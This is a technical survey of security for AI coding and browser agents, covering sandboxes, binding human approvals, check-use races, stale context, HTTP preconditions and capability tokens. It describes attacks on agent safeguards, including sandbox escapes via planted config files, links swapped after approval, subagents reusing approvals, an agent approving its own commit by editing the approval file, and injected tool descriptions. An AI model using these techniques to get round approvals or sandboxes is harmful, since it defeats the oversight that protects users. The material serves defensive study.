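A sandbox limits the effects of a command whatever the command turns out to do. If the kernel blocks writes outside the project, it blocks them whether they come from a shell, a makefile or a library that the runtime never inspected. The limits also apply to child processes, including ones the runtime has lost track of. Li and colleagues found that a task number in the coding agents they tested can refer to a wrapper around a program rather than the program itself, so the program may keep running after the agent reports that it has stopped.

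But a sandbox can't distinguish wanted from unwanted actions within its limits. An agent allowed to edit the project can also delete everything in it. A command check can help by requiring a person's approval for commands that delete files or publish code.

| | Checking the command | Confining the process |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule covers | The program and its arguments | Files, connections and processes |
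| Unfamiliar script or option | May have any effect the user's account allows | Same limits as any other program |
| Harmful action on a permitted file | Can stop it or ask, if it recognises the command | Allows it |
| Main cost | Constant upkeep for each program | Blocks some legitimate tools |

A runtime can combine command checks with a sandbox if it treats the command as a hint. Installing packages usually requires network access, while running the project's tests may not. Sandlock lets a developer withdraw network access when the test program starts. Wang and Zheng call the command's arguments a signal and not a boundary, because hostile code can rename a tool or write its own version of it. If the runtime misses the signal, the tests keep their network access, but the original sandbox still applies.

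A sandbox around commands doesn't automatically cover the rest of the agent. In Commey's tests, 66 of 74 attacks succeeded against a tool allowlist alone, and adding a sandbox reduced that only to 56. Li and colleagues judge a protection by three long-established criteria: programs can't bypass it, they can't tamper with it, and it is small enough to verify. A check inside one tool fails the first criterion if another tool can perform the same action.

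A confined program can also use an unconfined one to get around its restrictions. Garfinkel gives the example of a system service that returns account information to any program that can reach its socket, even if the sandbox stops that program from reading the files that hold the information. The service is then a confused deputy, so a sandbox has to restrict connections to local services as well as access to files.

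The program that builds the sandbox can have check-use races of its own, as the runc flaws showed. *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* describes newer Linux mount calls that accept descriptors instead of paths. Its researchers tested 194 releases of three container runtimes and detected, among other problems, an older vulnerability that runc had fixed and later reintroduced. A sandbox also can't protect against flaws in the kernel that enforces it. Wang and Zheng recommend small virtual machines, each with its own kernel, when one machine runs hostile programs from different customers.

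### Files that other software runs later

A sandbox normally lets an agent write to the project, and other software may later run what the agent wrote. An editor can run tasks from a settings file when someone opens the folder, and a build server can run a workflow stored in the repository. These programs run outside the agent's sandbox, often with the developer's full rights. Commey cites a series of seven sandbox escapes, most of which used such files instead of breaking the sandbox.

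The kernel correctly allowed each write, because the rules permitted writing to that file. The harm came later, when another program treated the file as instructions. The developer might not open the folder until days after the agent's session ended, so watching the agent's processes more closely wouldn't have prevented the harm.

Commey's broker requires approval before an agent writes files that other tools are known to run, such as shell scripts, build-server workflows and editor settings. Its rules also cover the files that make a directory count as a Python virtual environment or a git repository. Some tools identify these directories by their contents, so a rule based on a directory's name would miss those with other names. For example, editors recognise a virtual environment, a directory with its own copy of Python, by the files in it, and may then run the Python program they find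 there.

This works only for files on the list. A new editor extension may run a type of file that nobody has added. The list also can't cover ordinary source code, because the agent's job is to write it, and the developer will probably run what the agent writes. Developers can reduce this risk by running the project's tests and tools in a sandbox too, although that may be inconvenient for an editor they use all day.

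Another approach is to keep the agent's changes separate until someone has checked them. Sandlock can store writes in a temporary layer, show what changed, and then apply the changes to the project or discard them. Rashidi describes YoloFS, a file system for agents that also stages changes. The researchers who proposed it had reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. Many of these frameworks offered only unrestricted file access or constant requests for approval.

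Staging prevents an editor from running a planted file before the review, but it can't undo a message the agent has already sent over the network. The runtime has to apply exactly the files the reviewer saw, so it must stop the agent's processes from editing the temporary layer once the review begins.

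## Binding a human approval to what was reviewed

A person's approval is a check, but the gap between it and the action is much longer than for an automated check. A file tool may open a path microseconds after checking it, while a request for approval can wait minutes for an answer. In that time the agent can run other tools, a colleague can change the project, and a link can be changed to point elsewhere. Commey's broker accepts an approval for up to ten minutes, over 20 million times as long as the 28-microsecond gap that let attackers exploit runc.

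The person decides whether to approve an action based on what the prompt displays. Just before the action runs, the runtime needs a record it can use to check whether the request is still the one the person approved.

### What the record has to contain

When a request needs approval, Commey's broker stores a record of it and gives the agent an identifier. The reviewer approves or denies the request in a separate program, and the agent then resends the request with the identifier. The broker resolves the request again and compares the result with the record. Each item in such a record lets a broker detect a different change.

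| Item in the record | Change it detects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Another agent, user or session presents the approval | A second agent uses the first one's approval |
| Tool | The request uses a different tool | Approval to read a file serves to overwrite it |
| Exact arguments | The request has different parameters | A payment of 20 becomes 2,000 |
| Resolved object | The same name leads to something else | A link now points to another file |
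| Contents or repository state | The same object holds different material | A commit includes another file |
| Expiry time | None, but it limits how long the approval lasts | The agent uses yesterday's approval |
| Number of uses | The agent presents the approval again | One approved payment happens twice |

If the request would create a file, the broker records that the file doesn't exist, so the approval lapses if one appears in the meantime.

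The sequence looks like this, where `operation` includes the first five items in the table:

```
# When the request arrives
operation = resolve(request)
record    = save(operation, expires = now + 10 minutes)
show(operation)                    # the same data as the record

# When the agent presents the approval
current = resolve(request)         # a fresh lookup
refuse unless record is approved, unexpired and unused
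refuse if current differs from record
mark record as used
run(current)
```

The comparison is itself a check, so `run` must act on the object that the runtime has just compared, for instance through a descriptor. Otherwise the target can still change between the comparison and the action, though this window is shorter than the one between review and comparison. The runtime should also compare the operation in its final form, after filling in defaults and expanding any templates, because those steps can change what the action does.

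If the runtime crashes between the last two lines, it has used up the approval without performing the action, and the person has to approve it again. If the lines were in the opposite order, a crash between them could let the action happen twice. *Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) recommends using up the approval and releasing the action in one step, or attaching a token that lets the runtime recognise a repeat.

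The agent must not be able to edit the records. When Commey ran the broker without confining the agent's own process, the agent could approve its own commit by changing the file that stores approvals. The reviewer's program can also accidentally make a used approval valid again by saving an old copy of that file. The broker and the reviewer's program therefore lock the file throughout each update.

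### Records that omit the arguments or the requester

An approval check can fail because it omits one item, even if everything else matches. Kumar tested how four agent products connect an approval to the action that follows. In Agno AgentOS, a platform for running agents, an administrator approved a mock transfer of 20 units. The user who had requested it could then change the amount and recipient, and the platform transferred 2,000 units under the same approval. The platform had checked the call's identifier and whether the task was still waiting for approval, but not the arguments.

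Seven Agno releases, up to version 3.0.9, had this flaw, and Kumar knew of no fixed release as of 10 September 2026. Kumar tested a fix that stored the approved arguments and compared them before the transfer. It blocked the transfer with changed arguments and still allowed the original.

The second product, LangGraph Agent Server, allowed the same kind of substitution only if its operator let someone other than the approver edit a waiting action. Refusing such edits fixed the problem, but that doesn't suit applications where people need to revise pending work. Those applications can instead compare the action at the time of use with what was approved, and require a new approval if it was edited.

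OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, already made this comparison. It saved a record of the exact call with the paused task and refused to continue in all six trials where Kumar altered the call. Pausing a task for approval is therefore safe if the record is complete. Kumar chose these products because they work differently, so the results don't show how common the flaw is.

*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) tested whether Claude Code ties an approval to the agent that requested it. In 18 of 19 runs, a *subagent*, a second agent that the main one starts for part of a task, used a permission that Wang had given to the main agent. A prototype blocked this by recording the agent and session with each approval. Whether a runtime should block such reuse is a policy question. Wang assumed that a permission covers only the agent that received it, but acknowledges that Claude Code's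 approval prompt doesn't make this clear. Some users may want subagents to inherit the main agent's permissions so that they don't have to approve the same command several times.

### Two approvals that outlived a change

Commey found two approval flaws in an early version of the broker. In both, the requester, tool and arguments stayed the same between the review and the action.

In the first case, the agent asked to read `cert.txt`, a link to a test certificate, and the reviewer approved. A script then pointed the link to the password file `.env`. The approval still matched because the broker had recorded only the request's parameters, and the request still named `cert.txt`. The prompt had shown the certificate's real path, so a clearer prompt would not have helped. The fixed broker also records the resolved object, so the approval no longer matches if the link leads to a different file.

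The second flaw let an agent change the contents of a git commit after a reviewer had approved it. Git normally commits what is in its *index*, a staging area that the agent fills with `git add`, which needs no approval. After the agent staged a typo correction and the reviewer approved the commit, the agent could stage a second file, and the approved command would commit both. Recording the resolved object would not have detected the change, because the repository was still the same one. The fixed broker also records the repository's state, including the index and the latest commit on the current branch. It refuses `git commit -a`, which would include edits to tracked files that the agent has not staged.

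Commey measured the effect of these fixes by removing the object and the repository state from the records while keeping the exact request fields. Two more of the 74 attacks then succeeded, one for each flaw. The suite contains only six attacks on approvals, and Commey wrote these two after finding the flaws, so the result confirms what the extra items detect but doesn't estimate how many real attacks they would stop.

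The repository record omits some of the state that `merge`, `reset`, `checkout` and `rebase` can use or overwrite. A git branch is a name for a commit, and the name can move to a different commit. The record covers the current branch but not every other branch. If a reviewer approves merging the branch `feature` and someone then adds a commit to it, the approval may still match, and the merge will include work the reviewer never saw. The record also omits edits in the working files, which some of these commands can overwrite. Commey states that the broker doesn't give the same guarantee for these commands as for commits, and that to do so it would have to record the exact commits the names refer to. A merge would then use the commit's hash instead of the branch's name.

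### Prompts that show the wrong target

Comparing the action with the record is useless if the person saw something else. *GhostApproval*, published by the security company Wiz in July 2026, reports that six coding assistants could act on a file other than the one shown to the user. This is the planted-link alias failure that Commey also reports, not a race. Comparing the target at review and at use would have found no difference, so the prompt has to show the resolved path.

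Three of the six changed the file before the user could decide, which is a more basic problem. Amazon Q offered an "Undo" button after the write, Windsurf showed the option to accept or reject too late, and Augment didn't ask at all. An approval record can't help in these cases because the action comes before any approval.

Amazon, Cursor and Google treated the reported behaviour as a vulnerability and fixed it. Anthropic rejected the report as outside Claude Code's threat model. It argued that users confirm they trust a folder before working in it, and then approve the edit themselves, so the decision is theirs. Wiz replies that people can't give informed consent if the prompt names the wrong file.

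Wiz has the better argument about the prompt. A user who trusts a project has not agreed to let an edit to a project file change their command shell settings, and the prompt is the only place where they could notice that it would. But Anthropic's position has some force in practice, because someone who trusts a folder will probably run its build scripts, and unless a sandbox confines them, those scripts can change the same settings without any link. Anthropic's position also depends on nothing happening before the user confirms trust. Rashidi records a flaw, CVE-2026-21852, in which Claude Code could leak a user's API keys to a malicious project before that point. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.65.

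Wiz found that Claude Code versions from 2.1.173 onward resolve links and warn the user before writing to sensitive files. Anthropic told Wiz that the warning had shipped in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz sent its report. However, Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, and neither company has publicly explained the discrepancy. When Wiz published its findings on 8 July 2026, Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the reports but had not announced fixes. Google is one of the vendors that Wiz credits with a fix, and SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes that Google owns Wiz.

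An approval prompt can also leave out part of a command. Kumar found that OpenClaw 2026.2.23 showed only part of some shell commands but ran them in full after approval. The next release, 2026.2.24, compared the displayed text with the full list of arguments and refused the command if they didn't match. A runtime can prevent such mismatches by generating the prompt from the stored record instead of from a separate summary.

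### Effects that the record doesn't mention

A record can match the command exactly and still omit some of its effects. Wang allowed the exact command `git commit -m "wip"` in a repository with a *hook*, here a script that git runs before each commit. The hook staged every changed file. In 9 of 20 runs, the commit included an edit to a notes file that the task didn't call for. Wang's prototype would have blocked only one of the nine, in which the agent had added a second command to the approved one. In the other eight, every recorded item matched. Wang built this repository for the test, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary projects.

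Commey's broker avoids this case by running git with hooks turned off. The reviewer can then rely on the index to describe the commit accurately, but projects that use hooks to run tests or format code lose that step.

Another approach is to predict a command's effects and include them in the approval prompt. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Approval Laundering*, compared 111 approval records with what happened when the commands ran. They looked for six kinds of effect, such as writing files or using the network, and found that 40 records omitted at least one. In one example, an approved command to install packages also ran a project script that wrote a file.

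The researchers then predicted effects from information available before the command ran, such as project configuration files. In a test on 17 workflows, adding these predictions to the records reduced missing effects from 10 to 3. Predictions can also be too broad. A general rule for package installation predicted network access in a case where the researchers observed none. A reviewer who often sees warnings about effects that never happen may stop reading them.

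### Tools that change after approval

Some approvals cover all future uses of a tool. A user may approve an MCP server once and then work with it for months, so its tools can change between that approval and any later use.

*CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes such a flaw in Cursor, whose project settings can list MCP servers, each with a name and the command that starts it. Cursor prompted the user to approve each new entry but tied the approval only to the entry's name. Anyone who could edit the shared project could later replace the command, and Cursor would run the new one without another prompt. A notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists versions up to 1.2.4 as affected (*CVE-2025-54136*, 2025).

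Charikov and colleagues found that Cursor 1.3 asks for approval again after any change to an entry, even an added space. Comparing the exact text is simple and hard to get around, but it prompts users about changes that have no effect. Cursor could avoid these prompts by comparing the parsed command and arguments instead. The comparison would then have to use the same parser as the code that starts the server, or the two could parse the same entry differently.

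The tools themselves can change in the same way. An MCP server sends the client a definition of each tool, with its name, description and parameters, and can send different definitions later. A changed description matters even if the agent never calls the tool, because the client normally gives the description to the model, which may follow instructions hidden in it.

A client can detect such changes by *pinning* each definition. It stores a hash of the complete definition when the user approves the tool, and computes the hash again whenever the server sends its list:

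```
for each tool in server.list_tools():
    if hash(tool.definition) == approved[server, tool.name]:
        give the definition to the model
    else:
        withhold the tool
        show the user what changed and ask again
```

The client must withhold the new definition from the model until the user approves it, because a malicious description could otherwise take effect while the approval prompt is still open. The record must also identify the server, because two servers can offer tools with the same name.

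Pinning a tool's definition doesn't pin the program behind it. A server can keep the same description and start sending its users' data elsewhere. If the server runs on the user's machine, the client can also record a hash of its program and libraries. A launch command that downloads the latest version each time would defeat this, even if the command's text never changes. The client can't inspect a remote server's code, so it has to limit what each call sends and treat each answer as untrusted.

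Rashidi observes that researchers study check-use races and MCP threats separately, although both come from relying on state that may have changed since it was checked. The items in an approval record apply to both. Cursor and Agno have the same flaw, because in each case the software stored an identifier but not the arguments.

### How strict to be

Every item in the record gives harmless changes another way to cancel an approval. Suppose that changes to the recorded state happen at random, on average every m minutes, and that the reviewer takes t minutes to answer. The chance that the approval is already out of date when the answer arrives is

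1 − e^(−t/m)

If the reviewer takes five minutes and the record covers a whole project that changes every ten minutes on average, about 39% of approvals will be out of date. If the record covers only a few files that change once an hour, the figure falls to 8%. The record should therefore include everything that can alter the action's effect and nothing else.

A runtime can sometimes avoid asking for approval again by keeping the approved version. Git can save the staged files as a *tree*, identified by a hash of its contents, and later make a commit from that tree, so the commit contains exactly what the reviewer approved even if the agent has staged other changes since. This doesn't work for actions that depend on the latest state, such as paying an invoice that the supplier has since corrected.

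Another way to reduce prompts is to approve a pattern, such as any command that begins with `npm run test`. The record then can't include the exact arguments, because nobody has seen them yet. Approving a pattern may be reasonable for sandboxed commands, but it gives up most of the protection described above.

Commey's full system produced 8 approval prompts in 46 ordinary operations, about one in six. A simulated reviewer approved them all, so the test measures how often a person would have to respond, but not how carefully they would read the later ones. Kumar also used scripted approvals.

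A record of what was reviewed doesn't help if the reviewer misjudges an action that the prompt displays correctly. The broker held 14 of Commey's 74 attacks for a reviewer, who never answered in the test. When Commey removed the approval requirement, which has much the same effect as a reviewer who always agrees, 13 of those 14 succeeded. The 13 included direct requests to read `.env` by its own name. The prompt also displays the agent's reason for the action, and an agent under an attacker's control can write a persuasive one.

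## Data that changes between two tool calls

An agent often makes one call to read data and another to act on it. For example, it finds a free hour in a calendar and then books it, or checks a balance and then pays a bill. Between the two calls, the model takes a second or more to process the first result and generate the next call, and someone else can change the data in that time. If that happens, each call may still pass its own check and reach the right record, but the agent acts on outdated data.

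### Why no descriptor spans the two calls

For a local file, the runtime can keep a file descriptor open from check to use. A remote service instead sends the agent a copy of the data with an identifier, such as "event 42", which the service looks up again for each request. Nothing the agent holds stops another user from editing the record between requests. Even a lasting handle to the record wouldn't be enough, because the identifier usually still refers to the same record and only the contents have changed.

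The old copy also stays in the model's context, the text the model receives each time it runs. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that maintains a shop's code. The agent read that orders of 100 or more ship free, and then someone lowered the threshold to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent answered that the order did not qualify, because its context still contained the old threshold.

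### The first benchmark

Lilienthal and Hong describe their work as the first study of check-use races in agents based on language models. They built a benchmark called TOCTOU-Bench from AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office environments. They removed tasks designed to test prompt injection and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66 of 97. They then read through each task's reference sequence of calls and labelled the task as vulnerable if one call read the state of a resource and a later call assumed that it hadn't changed. This applied to 56 of the 66.

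Lilienthal and Hong tested three defences with GPT-4o, an older model. In *prompt rewriting*, a model rewords the user's request before the agent starts planning. For example, a request to check that a file exists and then open it becomes a request to open the file only if it exists at that moment. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. They think the effect was small because the requests left the agent little choice of tools. Rewording also can't add a conditional operation to a tool that lacks one, so the agent still has to read first and then act.

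For automatic detection, GPT-4o read the tools' descriptions and labelled every ordered pair of tools that could form a vulnerable sequence. A monitor that looked for those pairs in the agent's calls found 25% of the vulnerable cases in the reference sequences and 14% of those in the sequences the agent planned itself. Lilienthal and Hong attribute the low rates to the monitor's reliance on tool descriptions, which don't show what the user asked for.

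*Tool fusing* replaces a flagged pair of calls with one tool that performs both. In the Slack environment, this cut the average gap between the calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to interpret the first result before the second call. With all three defences in place, vulnerabilities appeared in 8% of executed trajectories (the sequences of calls the agent actually made), down from 12%.

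### What those numbers measure

The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, which make up 83% of the 66 tasks. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain the difference, but the 12% probably counts only the sequences the monitor flagged. A monitor that detects 14% of 55 vulnerable plans would flag about eight, which is 12% of 66. If so, the combined defences reduced the number of flagged tasks from about eight to about five, and most of the vulnerable plans went undetected before and after.

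Lilienthal and Hong also used labels in place of attacks. They didn't change any data between calls, so their results don't show how often an agent would do something harmful. In one task that the monitor flagged, the agent finds the Slack channel where Alice asked about a coffee mug and replies there. An outdated read might put that reply in the wrong place, whereas in a banking task it could send money that the user doesn't have. The benchmark counts each as one vulnerable task.

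The published log of the coffee mug task shows that fusing tool calls can leave a gap between the model's read and its action. The model read the channels, chose one and wrote its reply. The runtime then replaced the send call with a fused tool that listed the channels again just before sending the message. The new list came too late to affect the reply, which still depended on what the model had read earlier.

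Fusing would help more if the tool compared the new result with the old one, or applied the user's condition in code. Even then, the remote service would receive two requests, and another user's change could arrive between them. An attacker who can try repeatedly could still exploit a gap of 0.07 seconds.

### Newer models and outdated reads

Newer models also rely on outdated reads. Liu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 40 questions about the contents of files. They altered a fact in a file, let the agent read it, then immediately restored the original text, which contained the correct answer. The models answered 20, 15 and 24 questions correctly, compared with all 40 when the files didn't change. Adding a warning that the file had changed raised the scores to only 26, 23 and 31.

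Concord, a system by Liu and colleagues, records which file each passage in the context came from. When the file changes, Concord either updates the passage or removes it and requires the model to read the file again. With Concord, each model answered all 40 questions correctly and used fewer tokens than without any defence.

The experiment measured answers and did not include any writes. Concord also learned of each change through the tool that edited the file. For a remote calendar, it would have to poll the service for changes or rely on its notifications. A change can still arrive after the last update, so fresh context helps the model make a better decision but doesn't guarantee that it is still valid when the write happens.

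Coding agents face the same problem when someone else changes a file after the agent reads it but before the agent writes to it. Of the three agents that Li and colleagues tested, only Claude Code has a write tool that rejects edits based on the outdated version. But when a real model, gpt-6.1-sol, chose the actions, it preserved the other person's edit in all 99 valid runs, by rereading the file or appending to it.

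Li and colleagues conclude that the model's habits usually make up for the missing check. Even if the 99 runs were independent, the true rate of lost edits could be as high as 3%. Rereading also doesn't protect an edit made between the second read and the write.

### Pages that change before a click

Browser agents have this problem within a single step. The agent captures the page and the model chooses where to click, but the page may change in the several seconds before the click happens. *Atomicity for Agents* tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five cases on real websites, including eBay, Amazon and Google Sheets.

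| What changes | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription box appears where the agent is about to click | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 after the agent decides to buy it for at most $600 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiring state | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, the three agents that resisted layout changes, select a page element instead of a screen position. If a button moves, the click still goes to that button, and if the button disappears, the click usually fails. Like a descriptor, a reference to an element fixes the target but not the data around it, so these agents still bought the ticket after its price had risen.

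Some of the failures would do little harm. In two of the real-website cases, the agent only has to report a share price or the price of Bitcoin. These prices change every few seconds, so an agent that takes ten seconds to plan will often report an old one. An expired password makes the login fail. The layout and purchase cases are more serious because they can make the agent do something the user didn't want.

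The researchers' defence starts recording changes to the page's elements and layout when the agent captures the page. It checks this record just before the agent acts, and cancels the action and alerts the user if it finds a change. The researchers added the defence to one of the ten agents, a sample application from OpenAI, and ran all 14 cases ten times each. The agent failed at least once in every case without the defence, and never failed with it. A warning in the system prompt made no measurable difference.

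A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the final check and the click. The researchers tried to exploit it by timing a page change to fall within it. They succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials with a fixed delay and 3 of 1,000 with a random one. At the lower rate, an attacker would need about 1,500 tries for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. That is a lot of visits from one user's agent, but a popular page could receive as many from different agents.

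The defence may also interrupt legitimate work, such as when an advertisement refreshes, and the researchers don't report how often this happens. An agent that takes ten seconds to plan would rarely get to act on a page whose price updates every few seconds. The defence monitors only the page, so it can't detect a price change on the shop's server that the page doesn't show yet.

*Atomicity for Agents* proposes removing the remaining gap by having browsers let an agent submit an action together with a condition, such as the identity and position of a button. The browser would perform the action only if the condition still held. No such function exists for clicks, but many databases and web services already offer something similar for changes to stored data.

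### A condition that the service tests

A *precondition* is a condition that the service tests as part of the action itself. The service compares the versions and writes the change in one step, so the model can take as long as it needs to decide. Database designers call this *optimistic concurrency control*. Reading a record doesn't lock it, and a write fails if the record has changed since the read.

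HTTP supports preconditions through two headers. When a client reads a record, the service can include an `ETag`, a label for the record's current version. The client returns the label in an `If-Match` header with its update. If the label no longer matches the current version, the service rejects the update with status 412, "Precondition Failed".

Suppose an agent has to find a different room for a meeting. Here, the ETag is simply the version number.

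| Time | Event | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | The agent reads event 42, on Tuesday at 10:00 in room A, and the runtime stores the ETag `"7"` | 7 |
| t2 | A colleague moves the meeting to Thursday | 8 |
| t3 | The runtime sends the event with room B and `If-Match: "7"`, and the service refuses the update | 8 |
| t4 | The agent reads the event again and looks for a room that is free on Thursday | 8 |

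Without the precondition, the update at t3 would have replaced the whole event and moved the meeting back to Tuesday.

The service can implement this with a version column in its database:

```
UPDATE events
SET day = 'Tuesday', room = 'B', version = version + 1
WHERE id = 42 AND version = 7;
```

If the version is now 8, no row matches and the database changes nothing. The service detects this from the number of rows changed and reports the conflict. The test and the change have to be in the same statement, or in a transaction that protects both. If the service reads the version first and then sends an unconditional update, it creates its own check-use gap.

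A *transaction* groups several database operations so that all of them take effect or none do. At the strictest level, called *serializable*, the outcome must be the same as if the transactions had run one at a time. The database cancels any transaction that would break this rule, and the tool can try again.

A tool shouldn't keep a transaction open while it waits for the model's output, because this can block other users or make a conflict more likely. It should open the transaction after the model has selected an action, read the data again, and check that the data still supports that action before writing. If the tool skips this check, the transaction protects only against changes made after it began.

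Transactions are most useful when a decision depends on several records. Suppose an agent checks an account balance and then approves an invoice. The invoice's version number doesn't change when the balance does, so the tool has to check both records in the same transaction. Anything else that changes the balance must follow the same rules, or a payment could change it between the check and the approval.

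### Checking the version or the facts

A version check refuses the action after any edit to the record, even a corrected typo. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares this with checking only the facts that make an action safe. For example, an agent may want to publish a data snapshot that has passed validation. Adding an audit note changes the version, but the snapshot is still safe to publish unless it later fails validation.

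The researchers tested 16 operations on a PostgreSQL database and made a competing change between check and use. The middle column shows how often each method blocked an action after a harmless change. The other two columns are shares of all decisions.

| Method | Unsafe writes | Blocked after a harmless change | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check, then a separate write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
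| Version check within the write | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Check of the relevant facts within the write | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Serializable transaction that checks the facts | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

A separate check gave no protection because the competing change always came just after it. When Zheng and colleagues let competing changes arrive at random times, the separate check led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. A separate check therefore works fairly well against accidents but not against an attacker who controls the timing. The 80% figure depends on the mix of changes they chose, so it can't be used to predict how often a version check would block harmless actions in a real service.

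A check of the relevant facts works only if its author has listed all of them. Zheng and colleagues tested such a check on five hazards missing from its list, such as an expired approval and a new reference to a file that the agent was about to delete. It missed all five. The version check caught the three that changed the record itself but missed the two that changed data in other tables.

After the researchers added the new reference to the list, the check caught it if it was already in the database, but not if another user was adding it while the deletion began. The addition and the deletion both had to take the same lock before starting to prevent this. The lock increased the median time for a deletion from 2.11 to 2.31 milliseconds.

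A version check is the safer default for a single record because it doesn't require a complete list of hazards. Checking only the facts the action depends on makes sense when harmless edits are common and the developers know exactly what those facts are.

With a version check, the runtime should store the version number and add it to the write. When Zheng and colleagues used the number that the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when they used the runtime's record. In 43.7% of its requests, Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had seen, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version. Models that copied the number reliably caused far fewer unsafe writes, but an agent following injected instructions could change the number on purpose.

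### What to do after a refusal

After a refusal, the runtime must not fetch the new version number and resend the same update, because it would pass the check and overwrite the colleague's change. The model has to reconsider the action using the current data, and if a person approved the original action, they need to review the new one.

Zheng and colleagues tested how four small models responded to a refused call when no retry was safe. When the refusal notice mentioned only a version change and included a possibly outdated copy of the data, the models retried in 48.2% of cases. Supplying the current data instead reduced this to 26.6%. The rate fell to 5.2% when the notice also explained that a precondition had failed, and to 1.6% when it named the precondition. A check of the relevant facts would block these retries, but a version check could let one through if it carried the new version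 number.

A connection can also fail after the service has applied an update but before the agent receives the answer. If the agent sends the update again with `If-Match: "7"`, the service rejects it because the first update created version 8. The precondition prevents a duplicate, but the runtime has to read the record to find out whether the first attempt worked. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends checking for the intended result before retrying after any unclear answer. That check is more important when the service has no preconditions, since a second request could repeat a payment.

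### When a service offers no precondition

Some services ignore `If-Match` and apply the update even if the record has changed. A developer can check for this by sending an update with a wrong label to a test record. If the service accepts it, the runtime needs another way to protect the write.

If a service doesn't support version checks, the agent may still be able to include a limit in the action itself. For example, it can place an order with a maximum price, or use a transfer that fails if the account doesn't have enough money. The service then tests the condition that matters to the user.

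Smaller writes also reduce the damage. In the meeting example, the agent could keep the new day by changing only the room instead of replacing the whole event. It could also add a line to a shared list without resending the entire list. *CoAgent* (2026) calls a write that builds on the existing state a *read-modify-write*. Such a write preserves other people's edits but doesn't correct a decision based on old data. For example, Room B might be free on Tuesday but taken on Thursday.

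If neither option is available, the runtime can reread the record just before writing and stop if it differs from the version the model was given. Ordinary code should make this comparison, because waiting for the model would give the record time to change again. When a team's own agents are the only ones that write to a service, the team can also send all their writes through one process that rereads the record and finishes each update before starting the next. This doesn't protect against people who edit the record directly.

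A short gap between check and use may be acceptable for a calendar entry, which is easy to correct. For a large payment or a permanent deletion, the agent can prepare a draft and leave the final step to a person, who should check the current data in the service before confirming.

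## Permissions issued as capability tokens

In many agent runtimes, a tool runs with the user's full rights once a check has allowed the call. Several designs from 2026 instead issue a narrow permission for each action or subtask, often as a signed piece of text called a *capability token*. This limits what a hijacked agent can do, but it doesn't necessarily close the check-use gap. If the token contains only a path, the tool still has to look the path up, and by then it may point to a different target.

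### References and signed statements

Dennis and Van Horn introduced capabilities in 1966, in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*. In their design, a running program has a list of capabilities, each identifying an object and what the program may do with it. In Hardy's compiler story, the name and the permission came from different sources. A capability combines the two, so a deputy never applies its own authority to a name that someone else chose.

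A file descriptor works in much the same way. The program holds only a small number, such as 5, and the kernel keeps the reference to the open file in a table. A program can't gain access by guessing numbers, because each number selects an entry in that program's own table.

To create a signed token, the issuer writes the permission as text and adds a signature computed with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the issuer wrote the text and that nobody has altered it. Programs can therefore usefully send a token between machines, unlike a descriptor number. But the text only describes an object, and the program that receives it still has to find that object. Researchers call both tokens and descriptors capabilities, although only a descriptor leads to its object without another lookup.

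### How AgentCap authorises a call

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that issues a signed token for each approved request to an MCP tool. To pay a bill, for example, an agent proposes a call to `send_money` with an amount, a recipient and a declared intent, such as `pay_bill`. A policy engine outside the model issues a token only if seven conditions hold.

| Condition | In the payment example |
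|---|---|
| AgentCap has not suspended the agent | The agent has had few refusals |
| The catalogue contains the requested capability | `send_money` is listed |
| Protected arguments have an acceptable source | The recipient appears in the user's request |
| The policy permits the declared intent | `pay_bill` is on the tool's list |
| The agent's trust score is high enough | The score is at least 0.8 |
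| The agent holds the prerequisites in this session | It has a valid token for reading the balance |
| The new token would not create a forbidden combination | The agent holds no token that conflicts with payments |

The token identifies the agent, session, action, resource and intent, and sets an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. In the sample banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and allows one use. The agent presents the token with its call to a gateway, which verifies the signature, expiry time, remaining uses and agent. The gateway also checks that the issuer hasn't revoked the token and that the call matches the token's action and resource. It forwards the call to the tool only if all these checks pass.

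The model declares its own intent and could declare a false one, so the intent check only restricts it to purposes the policy allows for the tool. The source check catches an attack that the other conditions can miss. If a transaction record contains an injected instruction to pay an attacker, the tool and the declared intent may both be allowed, but the policy engine refuses to issue a token because the recipient appears only in untrusted content.

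The token has no field for the recipient, and the resource in the sample policy, `bank_account/transfers`, covers any transfer. AgentCap therefore depends on its wrapper, the trusted component that submits the agent's calls, to send the recipient that the policy engine checked. If another component could edit the call after the check, the token would also need to contain the arguments or a hash of them. Agno's approval flaw came from omitting the same information.

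AgentCap reduces an agent's permissions after repeated refusals. By default, the agent's trust score starts at 0.8, and each refusal or anomalous result cuts it by 30%. Each normal result raises the score by 1% of the gap between it and the maximum of 1. AgentCap suspends the agent after three bad results in a row.

With these defaults, one refusal lowers the score to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal results to get back to the 0.8 that the sample payment policy requires. An attacker who can't steal money could still stop payments by provoking a single refused call.

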